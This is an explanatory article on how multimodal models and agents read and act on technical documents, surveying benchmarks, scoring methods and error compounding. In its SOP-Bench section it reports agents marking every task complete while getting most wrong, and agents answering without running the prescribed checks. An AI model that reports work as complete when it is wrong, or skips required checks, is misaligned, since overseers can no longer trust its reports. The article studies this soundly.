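# Can language models use assembly manuals, engineering drawings and other technical documents, and how is this measured?

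## What it takes to use a technical document

A technical document is a text or drawing that people use to build, operate, repair or test something. Examples include the leaflet in a furniture box, the drawing set for a bridge and a laboratory protocol. Multimodal models, which are language models that accept images or video as well as text, can take such documents as input. Acting on a document correctly is harder than describing what is on the page, and researchers have built several benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with known answers) to test whether models can do it.

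Fitting a wall shelf from a leaflet without words shows why technical documents can be hard to use. Suppose one picture shows a bracket, a screw, an arrow and "4×". The person fitting the shelf has to read the figure as a 4 and recognise the screw as the long one, which looks much like the short one. She also has to work out whether the 4 means four screws for each bracket or four for the whole shelf. Researchers call this binding, which means connecting a printed value, symbol or label to the object it describes. She has to plan the order of the steps, because the board will cover the screw holes once it is on and no picture shows that. She then has to carry out the steps and notice any mistake, such as a bracket with its lip facing the wall, while she can still undo it.

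People, like models, can be good at some of reading, binding, planning and execution and bad at others. In *Cognitive Design Principles for Visualizations*, Heiser, Tversky and colleagues (2003) had Stanford undergraduates assemble a TV stand using only the photograph on the box, then write instructions for a novice. Everyone finished the stand, though some students put pieces in upside down or turned the unfinished side of the wood outwards along the way. Among students with weaker spatial ability, 86% wrote instructions that contained an impossible action, compared with 12% of the stronger group. Most of the weaker students could therefore build the stand but not describe the assembly correctly. A written test of a model measures only the description, so a model could easily pass it without being able to do the assembly.

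*LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division in classifying the errors that models made on large engineering drawings. It separates misreading a detail, attaching it to the wrong object, getting the relation between objects wrong, and failing in the final reasoning. It has no category for execution, because the models only answered questions.

### What each document leaves to the reader

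A written procedure is a numbered list of steps in words. By a common standard, it should have enough detail that someone with a basic understanding of the field can do the work unsupervised, so the text leaves out that basic understanding. Reading and binding are fairly easy here. Length tends to cause more trouble, because a step on page nine may depend on a choice the reader made on page two.

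IKEA supplies wordless assembly manuals for more than 9,500 products, according to *Benchmarking and Mechanistic Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Cross-Depiction Assembly Instruction Alignment* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026). Neighbouring steps can look almost identical. For example, one picture may show a leg next to the seat, and the next may show the same leg screwed into place. The manual also uses arrows, clean silhouettes and exploded views (parts drawn apart to show how they fit), while the builder sees hands and a half-finished object in a cluttered room. The pictures don't specify how tight a screw should be.

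An engineering drawing specifies the shape, dimensions and materials of a finished object, but mostly leaves the builder to decide how to make it. Drawings for a bridge or tunnel run to tens or hundreds of sheets, and the same beam may appear in a plan, a cross-section and a table of parts. *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that every line in the designer's computer file belongs to a named layer, such as one for all reinforcement bars, so an engineer can select, hide or edit all the bars at once. Printing discards these layers. If someone moved every bar onto the layer for outlines, the print would look exactly the same, but the file would be harder to edit.

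Circuit schematics leave out even more of the physical form. Symbols stand for components and lines for electrical connections, and a part at the top left of the page may sit anywhere on the real board. Much of the content therefore fits into a netlist, a text list of the components and of which terminals are connected. *EEschematic* (2025), a system that draws analogue circuits, stores the connections and component values in the netlist, and the positions and wiring of the drawing in a second file. The chemical industry uses a similar kind of drawing, the piping and instrumentation diagram. Graham Nasby (2012), writing in the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes it as an overview of a process, its physical components and its controls, with pipes, vessels, valves, pumps and instruments. It isn't to scale, so the length of a line between two tanks doesn't show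 how far apart they are. People need training to read these conventions, and the US Department of Energy (DOE, 2015) has a two-volume handbook for teaching them to staff at nuclear facilities.

A laboratory protocol is a written procedure for an experiment. It gives quantities, times and temperatures but leaves out tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and usually learned by doing or watching. For example, an experienced technician can see that a cell culture looks unhealthy but may not be able to explain how they can tell. Some protocols are also dual-use, meaning they are useful both for legitimate work and for causing harm. Vaccine researchers use methods for growing microbes, but an attacker could want them too. The tacit knowledge missing from such protocols may act as an accidental safeguard, so whether a model can supply it matters for security as well as usefulness.

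### How a model takes in a page

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It handles an image in much the same way. Software cuts the picture into small squares, called patches, and turns each patch into a token. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, gives the arithmetic. Each patch measures 28 by 28 pixels, so an image costs

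tokens = ⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Every model has a ceiling on tokens and on the length of the longer side, and the software shrinks any larger image before the model receives it. The ceiling is lower than one might expect. In Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* the worked example is an ordinary A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch, which comes to 1075 by 1520 pixels. That makes 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens. Older Claude models allow 1,568, so the page shrinks to 924 by 1307 pixels and each letter loses about a seventh of its height.

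Downscaling loses a tolerable amount of detail on an A4 page but far more on a large drawing. The architectural sheets that Li and colleagues collected have a median long side of about 6,800 pixels. Claude models from version 4.7 onwards accept images of up to 2,576 pixels on the long side and 4,784 tokens. To fit those limits, a 6,800-pixel sheet with the proportions of A4 must shrink to roughly 2,300 by 1,620 pixels, a third of its length and about a ninth of its area. A letter that was 20 pixels tall is then under 7, a quarter of the height of one patch. At that size a 3 and an 8 may well look the same, and if they do, the model can't recover the difference by reasoning.

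Limits vary between companies and have been rising. OpenAI divides images into patches of 32 by 32 pixels and lets developers choose a level of detail. For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, the "high" setting allows 2,500 patches, and the "original" setting keeps an image at full size, up to 30,000 patches. The same 6,800-pixel sheet would need about 32,000 patches, so the service would reject it at "original" and shrink its long side to about 1,900 pixels at "high". A sheet of 3,400 pixels, the median for the transport drawings in LED-BENCH, needs about 8,100 patches and keeps its full size at "original". The tester's choice of setting can therefore affect whether the small print reaches the model, and a low score may reflect the setting more than the model. In an exploratory test by Li and colleagues, higher input resolution generally raised accuracy.

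Cutting the sheet into pieces avoids the limit. *From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs* (2026) describes a system that divides each piping diagram into eight slices before a model reads them. An agent, meaning a model that works in a loop with tools such as running code or viewing pages until it submits a result, can zoom in on any part of the sheet. Both approaches can split a pipe across two images, and the halves then have to be joined.

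Sharper images mainly help with reading. OpenAI also warns that its models may struggle when meaning depends on whether a line is solid, dashed or dotted, have difficulty locating things precisely, and may count objects only approximately. Using engineering drawings requires all three abilities. A dashed line usually marks a hidden edge, so a model that mistakes it for a solid line misunderstands the object's shape even if it reads every number correctly.

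### How the tests keep score

A score means little without its chance level, the score expected from random guessing. Liu and colleagues use four-option questions, where chance is 25%, and yes-or-no questions, where it is 50%. A score of 55% would be well above chance on the four-option questions but only slightly above it on the yes-or-no questions. Chance is much lower in Zheng and colleagues' questions, which have six options, one to four of them correct, and require the model to pick the whole correct set. There are 6 + 15 + 20 + 15 = 56 possible sets, so chance is 1 in 56, or about 2%.

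Their rule is an example of exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right. Exact match suits engineering, where one wrong bolt makes a parts list wrong, but it produces scores lower than a model's accuracy on single facts. A model that judges each of the six options correctly 90% of the time, independently, gets all six right in only 0.9⁶, or 53%, of questions.

F1 gives partial credit. It combines precision, the share of the output that is right, with recall, the share of the target that the model found:

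F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a diagram has ten components and ten connections between them, and a model lists eight connections. If six of the eight are real, its precision is 75%. It has found six of the ten real connections, so its recall is 60%. Its F1 is 67%, while exact match would give it zero. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower number than an ordinary average is. This keeps a model from scoring well by listing too many connections. A model that listed all 45 possible pairs of components would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 22%, which gives an ordinary average of 61% but an F1 of 36%.

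Many papers also report a human baseline, the score of people who took the same test under stated conditions. A claim that a model "beats humans" is hard to interpret without knowing who those people were and what conditions they worked under. In the TV-stand experiment, with only a photograph to work from, the stronger students took 7.3 minutes on average and the weaker ones 12.7, so a robot that needed ten minutes would be slower than the stronger students and faster than the weaker ones. Experts with no time limit and novices with twenty minutes are also different baselines.

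When the concern is what people could do with a model's help, the relevant measure is uplift rather than the model's own score. Uplift is how much better people perform with an AI model than with other resources alone, such as a search engine and textbooks. A model can answer every question in a field and still give no uplift if its users cannot act on the answers or could have found them elsewhere. Trials often express uplift as a risk ratio, which is the success rate in one group divided by the success rate in the other. (The term "risk" comes from medicine, where the event being counted is usually an illness.) If 12 of 40 people succeed with a model and 8 of 40 succeed without one, the rates are 30% and 20%, and the risk ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 3.3, so the result is compatible with a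 large benefit but also with the model making people less likely to succeed. The ratio also doesn't show the base rate. Success rates of 3% and 2% give the same ratio of 1.5, but for most purposes that difference matters much less.

### Right answers that do not come from the document

None of these measures shows that the document affected the result. In a later round of the TV-stand experiment, Heiser and colleagues gave a new group of students instructions. The weaker students finished in 9.4 minutes, about three minutes faster than the weaker students who had only the photograph. The stronger students took about 7 minutes, as the stronger students had with only the photograph, and looked at the instructions 3.3 times on average, against 9.1 times for the weaker ones. The comparison is rough because it is between different students in separate experiments. Still, someone who tested only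 the stronger students would have seen flawless assembly with the instructions available, and could have credited the instructions even though those students hardly needed them.

Models have more ways than students do to answer correctly without using the image. *MMGist* (2026), which examined existing benchmarks for models that take images, attributes such answers either to wording in the question or options that leaves only one plausible answer, or to facts the model learned in training. On AI2D, a widely used set of questions about diagrams, models that received only the text answered 66.7% correctly. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 64% on its questions with the visual evidence removed, compared with about 26% for chance.

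It is unclear whether better models will rely more on the document. *Chimera* (2025) found that smaller models were the most prone to guessing answers from the wording of questions about diagrams, and suggests that larger models may rely more on the image. But larger models also have more background knowledge, and the Gemini result shows how well a model can do with that alone. Testers can detect some of this by asking the same questions without the document.

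In technical work the shortcut can be deliberate. The piping-diagram system first reads the equipment labels off the drawing. A separate model, which never sees the drawing, then reconstructs the connections from the list of labels, a summary of the process and a document of general design rules. This can work well where a plant follows the usual conventions. But if an engineer has departed from them, for example by adding a bypass around one pump, the model has no evidence of the bypass unless the labels or the summary happen to indicate it, and an operator may be consulting the diagram precisely to find that bypass.

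## Carrying out long written procedures

The hard part of a long written procedure is doing every step in the right order. Companies call such documents standard operating procedures, or SOPs, and use them for work like vetting business customers or classifying dangerous goods. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026), from a mostly Amazon-based team, tests agents on 2,411 tasks under 13 of these procedures. Experts in each field drafted the procedures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then refined the text and generated the software tools and test records, and the experts checked the results.

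### One task from start to finish

One of the shorter procedures covers registering a new patient. The agent receives the procedure's text, the patient's record and six tools, which return stored answers instead of contacting a real insurer. It has to check the patient's insurance and prescription cover, then score their habits. Patients get 0 points if they have never smoked, 1 if they used to smoke and 2 if they smoke now. Drinking adds 0 to 3 points, and exercise adds from −1 for "5+ times" to 2 for none. In one sample record, a 28-year-old smokes, drinks moderately and exercises "1–2 times", presumably a week, and so scores 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 points. The agent then reviews past surgery and chronic illness, and works out an overall risk level.

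Registration succeeds only if the insurance and the prescription cover are both "valid", the pharmacy check returns "yes", and the lifestyle risk and overall risk are both acceptable. The expected output is a report of the three check results, the two risk levels and the registration status. In the sample data, the 28-year-old has valid insurance, medium risk and a successful registration.

The text doesn't define how many points make a risk "medium" or which level rules a patient out. Another sample patient has only 3 lifestyle points but counts as high risk, so the level presumably also depends on medical history, with weights the text omits. A clerk could ask a colleague, but the agent has to get the levels from its tools.

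For each procedure, Nandi and colleagues measure the share of tasks that the agent marks as complete and the share it gets right. They ran the models with plain function calling, where the model calls tools until it has an answer, and with ReAct, where it writes out its reasoning before each call and must use at least one tool. Claude 4 Opus marked all 90 patient tasks complete with both methods, and got 92% right with function calling and 100% with ReAct.

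Patient registration was among the easiest procedures. Across all 13, Claude 4 Opus with ReAct had the highest average score, 72.4% (the paper also gives 73.8% in places). Claude Opus 4.5, the newest model in the test, scored 68.3% with ReAct, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 48.4%. No model scored above 58% on "Know Your Business", the procedure for vetting companies. Claude 4 Opus with ReAct marked every task in that procedure complete but scored 31%, so someone who saw only the finished reports would have had no sign that most were wrong.

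The agent loop sometimes affected scores more than the model did. On aircraft inspection, Claude 4 Opus scored 45% with function calling and 97% with ReAct. On traffic spoofing, a fraud-detection procedure, function calling scored higher, at 79% compared with 60% for ReAct.

Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025) reported much lower averages on the first version of the benchmark, 27% for function calling and 48% for ReAct. The difference can't be attributed to progress alone, because the benchmark also changed. A language model wrote the original procedures under human supervision, and the current version has three more procedures.

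### Why agents get procedures wrong

A wrong answer may mean that the model misunderstood a rule, skipped a step or called the wrong tool, or that the procedure was too vague to follow. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) separated some of these causes by rerunning SOP-Bench in July and August 2026 with four open models: Kimi K2.5, GLM 5, DeepSeek V3.2 and the much smaller Ministral 3 8B.

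Rewriting vague procedures more than halved DeepSeek V3.2's failures on the same tasks. Averaged over 12 procedures, the model got 61% of tasks right with the original text and 83% with the rewritten text, which named the tool and inputs for each step, gave thresholds for decisions and covered unusual cases. Only adding words like MUST and SHOULD made almost no difference. The gain may be slightly overstated, because Schabert and Peters corrected faults in their rewritten procedures using the same tasks that they later scored. But *SupChain-Bench* (2026), a test on supply-chain work, is consistent with this result. It reports the most reliable tool use from an agent that composed its own procedure instead of working from a supplied one.

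Clearer text also made it easier to guess the answer without following the procedure. On Know Your Business, Kimi K2.5 got 71 of 90 tasks right with the rewritten text, but in 34 of those it had used fewer than half of the prescribed tools. A compliance officer couldn't rely on those 34 answers, because the agent had skipped most of the checks. Models take the same shortcut on diagrams when they answer from the wording of the question, and ordinary scoring counts it as success.

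Schabert and Peters then had a server release the procedure one step at a time. Kimi's correct answers on Know Your Business fell from 71 to 54, but all 54 now had the tool calls behind them, compared with 37 before. Over 12 procedures, Ministral's rate of correct answers backed by tool calls rose from 61% to 67.5%. The three larger models gained nothing significant, and GLM 5 lost about three points. My best reading of that pattern would be

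 that the small model struggled to work out the next step from a long text, which the larger ones could already do. Feeding out single steps also has a cost where a procedure branches, since the agent can't look ahead. On video classification the four models lost 22 points on average.

These figures use a coarse measure that counts a run as following the procedure if the agent called at least half of the expected tools, in any order and with any inputs. When Schabert and Peters required calls to every expected tool, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5 followed the procedure slightly less often with step-by-step delivery than without it.

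Models can also do worse when they have to pick the right tools from a longer list. Nandi and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a video annotation procedure that needs six tools. It failed most tasks even with only those six available, getting 37% right, and got 20.8% right when the list also included 20 irrelevant tools.

Some failures are caused by errors in the test. In SOP-Bench's warehouse procedure, Schabert and Peters found that the barcode tool based its answer on whether the order number was odd or even. It disagreed with the answer key in 62 of 150 cases, so an agent that followed the procedure perfectly could score at most 59%. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 45% when it used the tool as instructed, and 57% when it ignored the tool and read the answer from the input data. Nandi and colleagues report a best score of 69% for this procedure, from Claude 4.1 Opus. They used 200 tasks, so the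 maximum may have been different, but the model may have gained some of its score by not following the procedure.

### How errors compound

Even a careful agent will fail if the procedure is long enough. Suppose it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never repairs a mistake. The probability that it completes n steps without error is then pⁿ. To find the length it can complete with probability s, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms, which gives n ln(p) = ln(s), and so

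n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success per step (p) | Success over 50 steps | Success over 100 steps | Length at s = 0.5 | Length at s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8% | 0.6% | 14 steps | 4 steps |
| 0.99 | 61% | 37% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 0.999 | 95% | 90% | 693 steps | 223 steps |

Cutting a model's error rate per step to a tenth lets it manage procedures about ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues therefore argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that short tests understate progress. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% per step hardly shows on a single question, but it increases the length a model can manage from 69 steps to 693.

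The formula requires a single value of p, which real procedures don't have. In SOP-Bench, the harder of the two referral abuse procedures has 28 steps and 12 decision points, and its average score is 84%. The video annotation procedure has only 8 steps, but its average score is 28%. To fit the formula, p would have to be 99.4% for the first procedure and 85% for the second. In this comparison, the content of the steps matters more than their number.

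To study the effect of length alone, Sinha and colleagues made every step equally easy and supplied the plan and all the facts needed. The model receives a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, was almost perfect on the first turn, but the share of runs without a mistake fell below half within 15 turns. With a constant 99% accuracy per step, that would have taken 69 turns.

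*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi et al., 2026) tested models on arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps, in which a step could depend on a result from up to seven steps earlier. The average accuracy of 15 open models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, fell from 63% on the shortest procedures to 20% on the longest.

That is a steep fall, but much smaller than the formula predicts. An accuracy of 63% over 5 steps implies a p of about 91%, and at that rate a model would finish 95 steps about once in 6,500 attempts. The gap is probably because the average mixes easy and hard cases. Accuracy on addition and subtraction, for example, was 35 points higher than on multiplication and division. Mixing has a large effect on long tasks. If an agent is perfect on half of its procedures and 98% reliable per step on the rest, its average is 99% per step, but it completes 100 steps 57%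 of the time rather than the 37% the formula gives.

On longer procedures, the models more often wrote out too few steps or gave no readable answer, so many of these failures were not arithmetic errors. The share of outputs with a readable answer fell by 25 percentage points between 5-step and 95-step procedures. For Qwen3-4B, the share with exactly the right number of steps fell by 54 points.

### Whether one error leads to another

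Qwen3-32B's early collapse on the running total suggests that its errors weren't independent. Sinha and colleagues tested this by rewriting the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measuring accuracy at turn 100. Large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect when the record had no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Because the researchers planted the errors, the difficulty of the task can't explain the result. They suggest that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

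Reasoning largely removed this effect. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason at length before answering were as accurate at turn 100 when their record of earlier updates was entirely wrong as when it was entirely correct. Accuracy was measured only on the latest update, so the result shows that old errors stopped causing new ones, but not that the models corrected the old ones.

Asking models to check their own work helped much less. When Sinha and colleagues told Gemma 3 models to recheck the total at every turn, accuracy improved at first. But the checks filled the space available for text, and accuracy then fell more sharply. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 hardly benefited, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the check itself. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents in long tasks, similarly concludes that self-correction is unreliable when a model relies only on its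 own judgement, and works better with an outside check.

Reasoning also lets a model do many more steps in a single response. In September 2025, Sinha and colleagues reported that GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 9,800 steps. At that rate, careless execution alone would almost never cause a 28-step business procedure to fail. But looking up and adding numbers involves no vague wording or choice of tools, so we can infer little from the result about those sources of failure.

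Agents doing more realistic work also make errors in clusters. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that after one wrong step, the next is roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Some of this increase could arise because errors are common throughout hard tasks. The paper also finds that invalid actions, the most frequent mistakes, mostly result from an earlier error in reasoning or planning. Anyone diagnosing failures by counting failed tool calls would therefore often identify the wrong cause.

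Small models can get stuck repeating a failed tool call. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that after a call failed, small models repeated it exactly in 19% of cases, although they had never chosen it before the failure. Most of the effect came from keeping the text of the failed call in the record, so the proposed remedy is to remove the call but keep the error message.

The formula is also too pessimistic in assuming that agents never recover from errors, though how much this matters depends on the agent. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B later corrected only 19% of its wrong steps, as judged by GPT-5.6 Terra. For an agent with 99% accuracy per step, that recovery rate would increase the length of procedure it completes half the time from 69 steps to about 85. Correcting half of its errors would increase it to 138. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents that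 had already recovered from one error recovered from 57% of later ones, and from 76% when the later error was of the same type. The rate for agents in general may well be lower, because these agents had already shown that they could recover.

Recovery from mistakes also depends on the feedback an agent gets. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, software-engineering agents often miss their own mistakes but recover anyway because their environment gives them detailed feedback, while agents that operate a computer through its screen tend to notice the error but stay stuck. The patient-registration agent gets less feedback than a software-engineering agent. If it enters the wrong risk level, no error message appears, and the report looks as complete as a correct one.

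## Matching furniture diagrams to a real assembly

IKEA-Bench, published by Liu and colleagues in April 2026, tests how well multimodal models can match the line drawings in an assembly manual to half-built furniture. An assistant watching through a phone camera would need to make that match to warn someone about a misplaced chair leg, which they may not otherwise notice until the seat fails to fit several steps later.

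*IKEA Manuals at Work* (Liu, Eyzaguirre and colleagues, 2024) is a dataset in which annotators linked each manual step to the matching part of videos people had posted online. The drawings and videos differ in level of detail as well as in appearance. One manual step corresponds to about eight smaller operations in the videos. For example, a single drawing may show all four legs being attached, while the video shows each leg in turn.

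### Six tasks and their scores

IKEA-Bench has 1,623 multiple-choice questions about 29 products. Four tasks match diagrams to video. Two diagnostic tasks use only videos or only diagrams, to show whether errors come from understanding the videos or the diagrams. The model gets four to eight still frames rather than the full video. Most wrong options show neighbouring steps, which contain nearly the same parts, so a model can't find the answer just by recognizing one part, such as a backrest.

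Liu and colleagues tested 17 open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), along with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. These are the scores with diagrams and no added text:

| Task | Chance | Best open model | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a video to one of four diagrams | 25% | 59.4% | 62.8% | 50% |
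| Judge whether a video matches a diagram | 50% | 63.7% | 65.1% | 30% |
| Find the current step in the whole manual | 25% | 59.3% | 65.0% | 53% |
| Pick the diagram of the next step | 25% | 41.2% | 41.7% | 22% |
| Judge whether two videos show the same step (diagnostic) | 50% | 63.7% | 67.4% | 35% |
| Put three diagrams in order (diagnostic) | 25% | 70.8% | 76.9% | 69% |

The best open model was Qwen3.5-27B on every task except the second, where the smaller Qwen3.5-9B did slightly better. Gemini 3 Flash beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on all six, with 65.3% on matching and 43.1% on the next step. The last column estimates how often Gemini 3.1 Pro knew the answer, if we assume that it either knows or guesses at random:

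share known = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

After the correction, judging whether a video matches a diagram looks much harder than picking the right diagram out of four, although the raw scores make it look slightly easier. It is also the task closest to a builder's question "Am I doing this right?", and an assistant that is wrong a third of the time wouldn't be much use. Real use would probably be harder still, because the task doesn't test whether a model notices an actual mistake, such as a panel fitted back to front. Its mismatched pairs combine a video with the diagram of a neighbouring step.

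Scores were lowest for predicting the next step. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the extra reasoning about assembly order, but some of the questions may have more than one right answer. According to *IKEA Manuals at Work*, a quarter of the products have more than one valid assembly sequence, and the Laiva shelf has eight. Of the 204 next-step questions, 24 are about that shelf.

Liu and colleagues argue that the Gemini models' small lead over the best open model points to a structural problem, not a shortage of training data. I would not put much weight on that

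 argument, because the lead is too small to interpret. With 320 matching questions, sampling error alone is about five points either way, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leads by 3.4. Newer models were also still improving. Among Qwen models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, matching rose from 49.1% to 53.1% to 57.8% over three generations.

The prompt may also have lowered scores, because it required the answer before the explanation and so gave models little room to reason in writing first. Such reasoning may well help here. *ProMQA-Assembly* (Hasegawa, Imrattanatrai and colleagues, 2025) contains 646 questions that require both an assembly video and its manual. Language models drafted the questions and people checked them. Reasoning models showed promising results.

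The benchmark's website, *IKEA-Bench* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026), describes the best average score as well below human level, but the researchers report no test of people. Liu and colleagues also write that they excluded three products because of blank, duplicated or inconsistent steps, yet their table of question counts includes all three. These products account for 140 questions, under 9% of the benchmark, which is too few to explain the low scores.

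### Adding a written description

Liu and colleagues tested whether the drawings were the obstacle by giving the open models diagrams alone, diagrams with a written description of each, or descriptions alone. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the descriptions from the diagrams, covering details such as parts, actions, fasteners and arrow directions. Of the 132 descriptions, 127 agreed with the dataset's annotations of which parts each step uses and joins. The researchers traced the five mismatches to faults in the source data. Their check didn't cover arrows or orientation, so mistakes there may have gone unnoticed.

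The descriptions helped models put diagrams in order but made them worse at matching diagrams to video. With descriptions alone, average accuracy on ordering rose by 23.6 percentage points and accuracy on matching fell by 5.1. With diagrams and descriptions together, ordering rose by 19.5 points and matching fell by 3.1. (The website gives a loss of 6 points for matching, but the scores of the individual models in the paper average to 3.1.)

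Describing a diagram and matching it to a scene therefore seem to be different abilities. The models had a largely accurate description of each step but often couldn't tell which step the video showed. Claude wasn't tested on matching, so the results don't show whether a model that describes diagrams this well can also match them to a scene.

Models seem to have more trouble with the video than with the manual. When they judged whether two clips showed the same step, 11 of the 17 open models scored below 53%, and the best of all 19 models, Gemini 3 Flash, reached only 71.1%. Better descriptions of the manual can't improve these scores. But a description may leave out the detail that distinguishes two neighbouring steps, so some of the errors models make when given the description without the diagram could come from the description.

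Adding text didn't lower every model's matching score. Qwen3.5-27B stayed at 59.4% on matching, and its ordering score rose from 70.8% to 93.8%. But it lost 11 points on finding the current step in the whole manual, where it could receive up to ten descriptions at once. Turning pictures into text could help a system that plans from the manual before building starts, as the robot system Manual2Skill does, but an assistant that follows a builder also needs to match the diagrams to the real assembly.

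The ordering scores call for some caution because there are only 65 ordering questions and the original manual pictures contain printed step numbers. Liu and colleagues removed references to step numbers from 23 descriptions, but they do not report masking the numbers in the pictures. If the numbers were visible, a model could have used them to order the diagrams without understanding what the diagrams show, though the modest scores suggest that few models did this consistently.

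### Diagrams and video inside the model

Liu and colleagues also looked for the cause inside four open models with roughly 8 billion parameters each. In these models, a visual encoder turns patches of an image into vectors (lists of numbers), and another component converts them into a form the language model can use. For each of 113 steps, the researchers averaged the encoder's vectors into one vector for the diagram and one for the video.

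They then compared the two sets using centred kernel alignment (CKA). Roughly, CKA is high if steps with similar diagrams also have similar videos. Let X be the table of 113 diagram vectors and Y the table of video vectors, each with its average subtracted. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two sets have the same arrangement, apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 means that there is no linear relation between them.

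CKA was between 0.001 and 0.006 in the three Qwen models and 0.101 in InternVL3.5-8B. After the conversion step, it was only 0.075 to 0.235. The project's website lists much higher values for the encoder, 0.43 to 0.58, with no explanation for the difference. A second test in the paper fits the lower figures better. For each diagram, the researchers found the most similar of 2,546 video frames. In the best model, that frame came from the right step for 6 of the 113 diagrams, compared with about one expected by chance.

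A model can match assembly videos to diagrams even when its encoder represents the two very differently. On Liu and colleagues' benchmark, Qwen3.5-9B matched 57.8% of videos to the right diagram, more than twice the chance rate, although its encoder's representations of diagrams and videos had a similarity (CKA) of only 0.006. InternVL3.5-8B had the highest encoder CKA of the four models and the lowest matching score, 39.4%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the encoder is the bottleneck, on the premise that no later reasoning can match diagrams and videos if the encoder puts them in separate regions. These results contradict that premise, because some information linking diagrams to videos must get through the encoder in a form that CKA misses.

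One reason may be that the averaging discards where things are in the picture, which can be the main difference between neighbouring steps. The language model instead receives a whole series of vectors for each image. CKA also gives most weight to the directions in which the vectors vary most. Shuffling the 113 pairs at random would give an average CKA of at least 1/112, or about 0.009, and more if the variation were spread over many directions. The Qwen values are below that minimum, which suggests that a few directions dominate. Those directions could reflect something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room, and hide a weaker relation that the language model can still use.

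A CKA near zero is therefore evidence that the encoder doesn't arrange diagrams the way it arranges videos of the same steps, but it doesn't prove that this causes the matching errors. A more direct test would be to train the encoder on pairs of drawings and real scenes and see whether matching improves, which Liu and colleagues suggest as future work.

They similarly argue that added text does harm by distracting models from the diagrams. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the share of attention on the diagrams (the weight the model gives them when it forms its answer) fell from 8.1% to 3.9% when text was added. Some fall was likely anyway, because the shares must add up to 100% and the text takes some of the total. The researchers also measured how closely each model's final internal state resembled its representation of the diagrams. These results fit the explanation in all but two models. With text, the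 resemblance fell by 39% in InternVL3.5-8B even though matching improved, and it rose by 24% in Qwen3.5-9B even though matching got worse.

### Following an assembly without the manual

If models have more trouble with the video than with the manual, they should also struggle to follow an assembly when there is no manual to match. *Flat-Pack Bench* (Chetan, Cai and colleagues, May 2026) tested this with 602 multiple-choice questions on 50 videos from the same dataset. Each question comes with a video and one or two of its frames, in which coloured regions and numbers mark the parts. The models never see the manual, so the scores don't directly measure how well they can read one.

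In the table, chance is the score from always choosing the most common option, and InternVL3-78B is the best open model.

| Question type | Share of questions | Chance | People | GPT-5 | InternVL3-78B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking: find the same part in two frames | 43% | 26.5% | 93.8% | 25.7% | 42.0% |
| Ordering: in what order did parts connect? | 26% | 27.7% | 93.5% | 40.7% | 43.9% |
| Timing: which part connected next, or last? | 17% | 30.1% | 93.2% | 53.4% | 39.8% |
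| Mating: which parts connect in the finished piece? | 14% | 36.8% | 97.7% | 49.4% | 34.5% |
| All questions | 100% | 26.74% | 94.18% | 37.71% | 41.03% |

GPT-5's total is low mainly because it did no better than chance on tracking, the most common type. If the four types counted equally, it would lead the open model InternVL3-78B by 42.3% to 40.0%. The comparison also favours InternVL3-78B because Chetan and colleagues report each model's best result across the prompt and video formats they tried, but ran GPT-5 in only one. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 32.89%, slightly below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

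The human score comes from computer science students. Three of them answered each question, and the majority answer counted. On a random subset of 186 questions, the students scored 98.9%. Crowd workers, also judged by majority vote, scored 72.6% on the same subset, and the two best open models scored 44% and 46%. Both groups of people clearly did better than the models, but the human score depends heavily on which group is used.

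Annotators commented on 200 wrong answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, using the model's summaries of its reasoning to find where it went wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro then sorted the comments into categories. About 37% of the errors were binding errors, in which the model failed to match a part marked in the still frame to the same part in the video. In another 32%, the model lost track of a part when the part turned, the camera moved or the scene cut.

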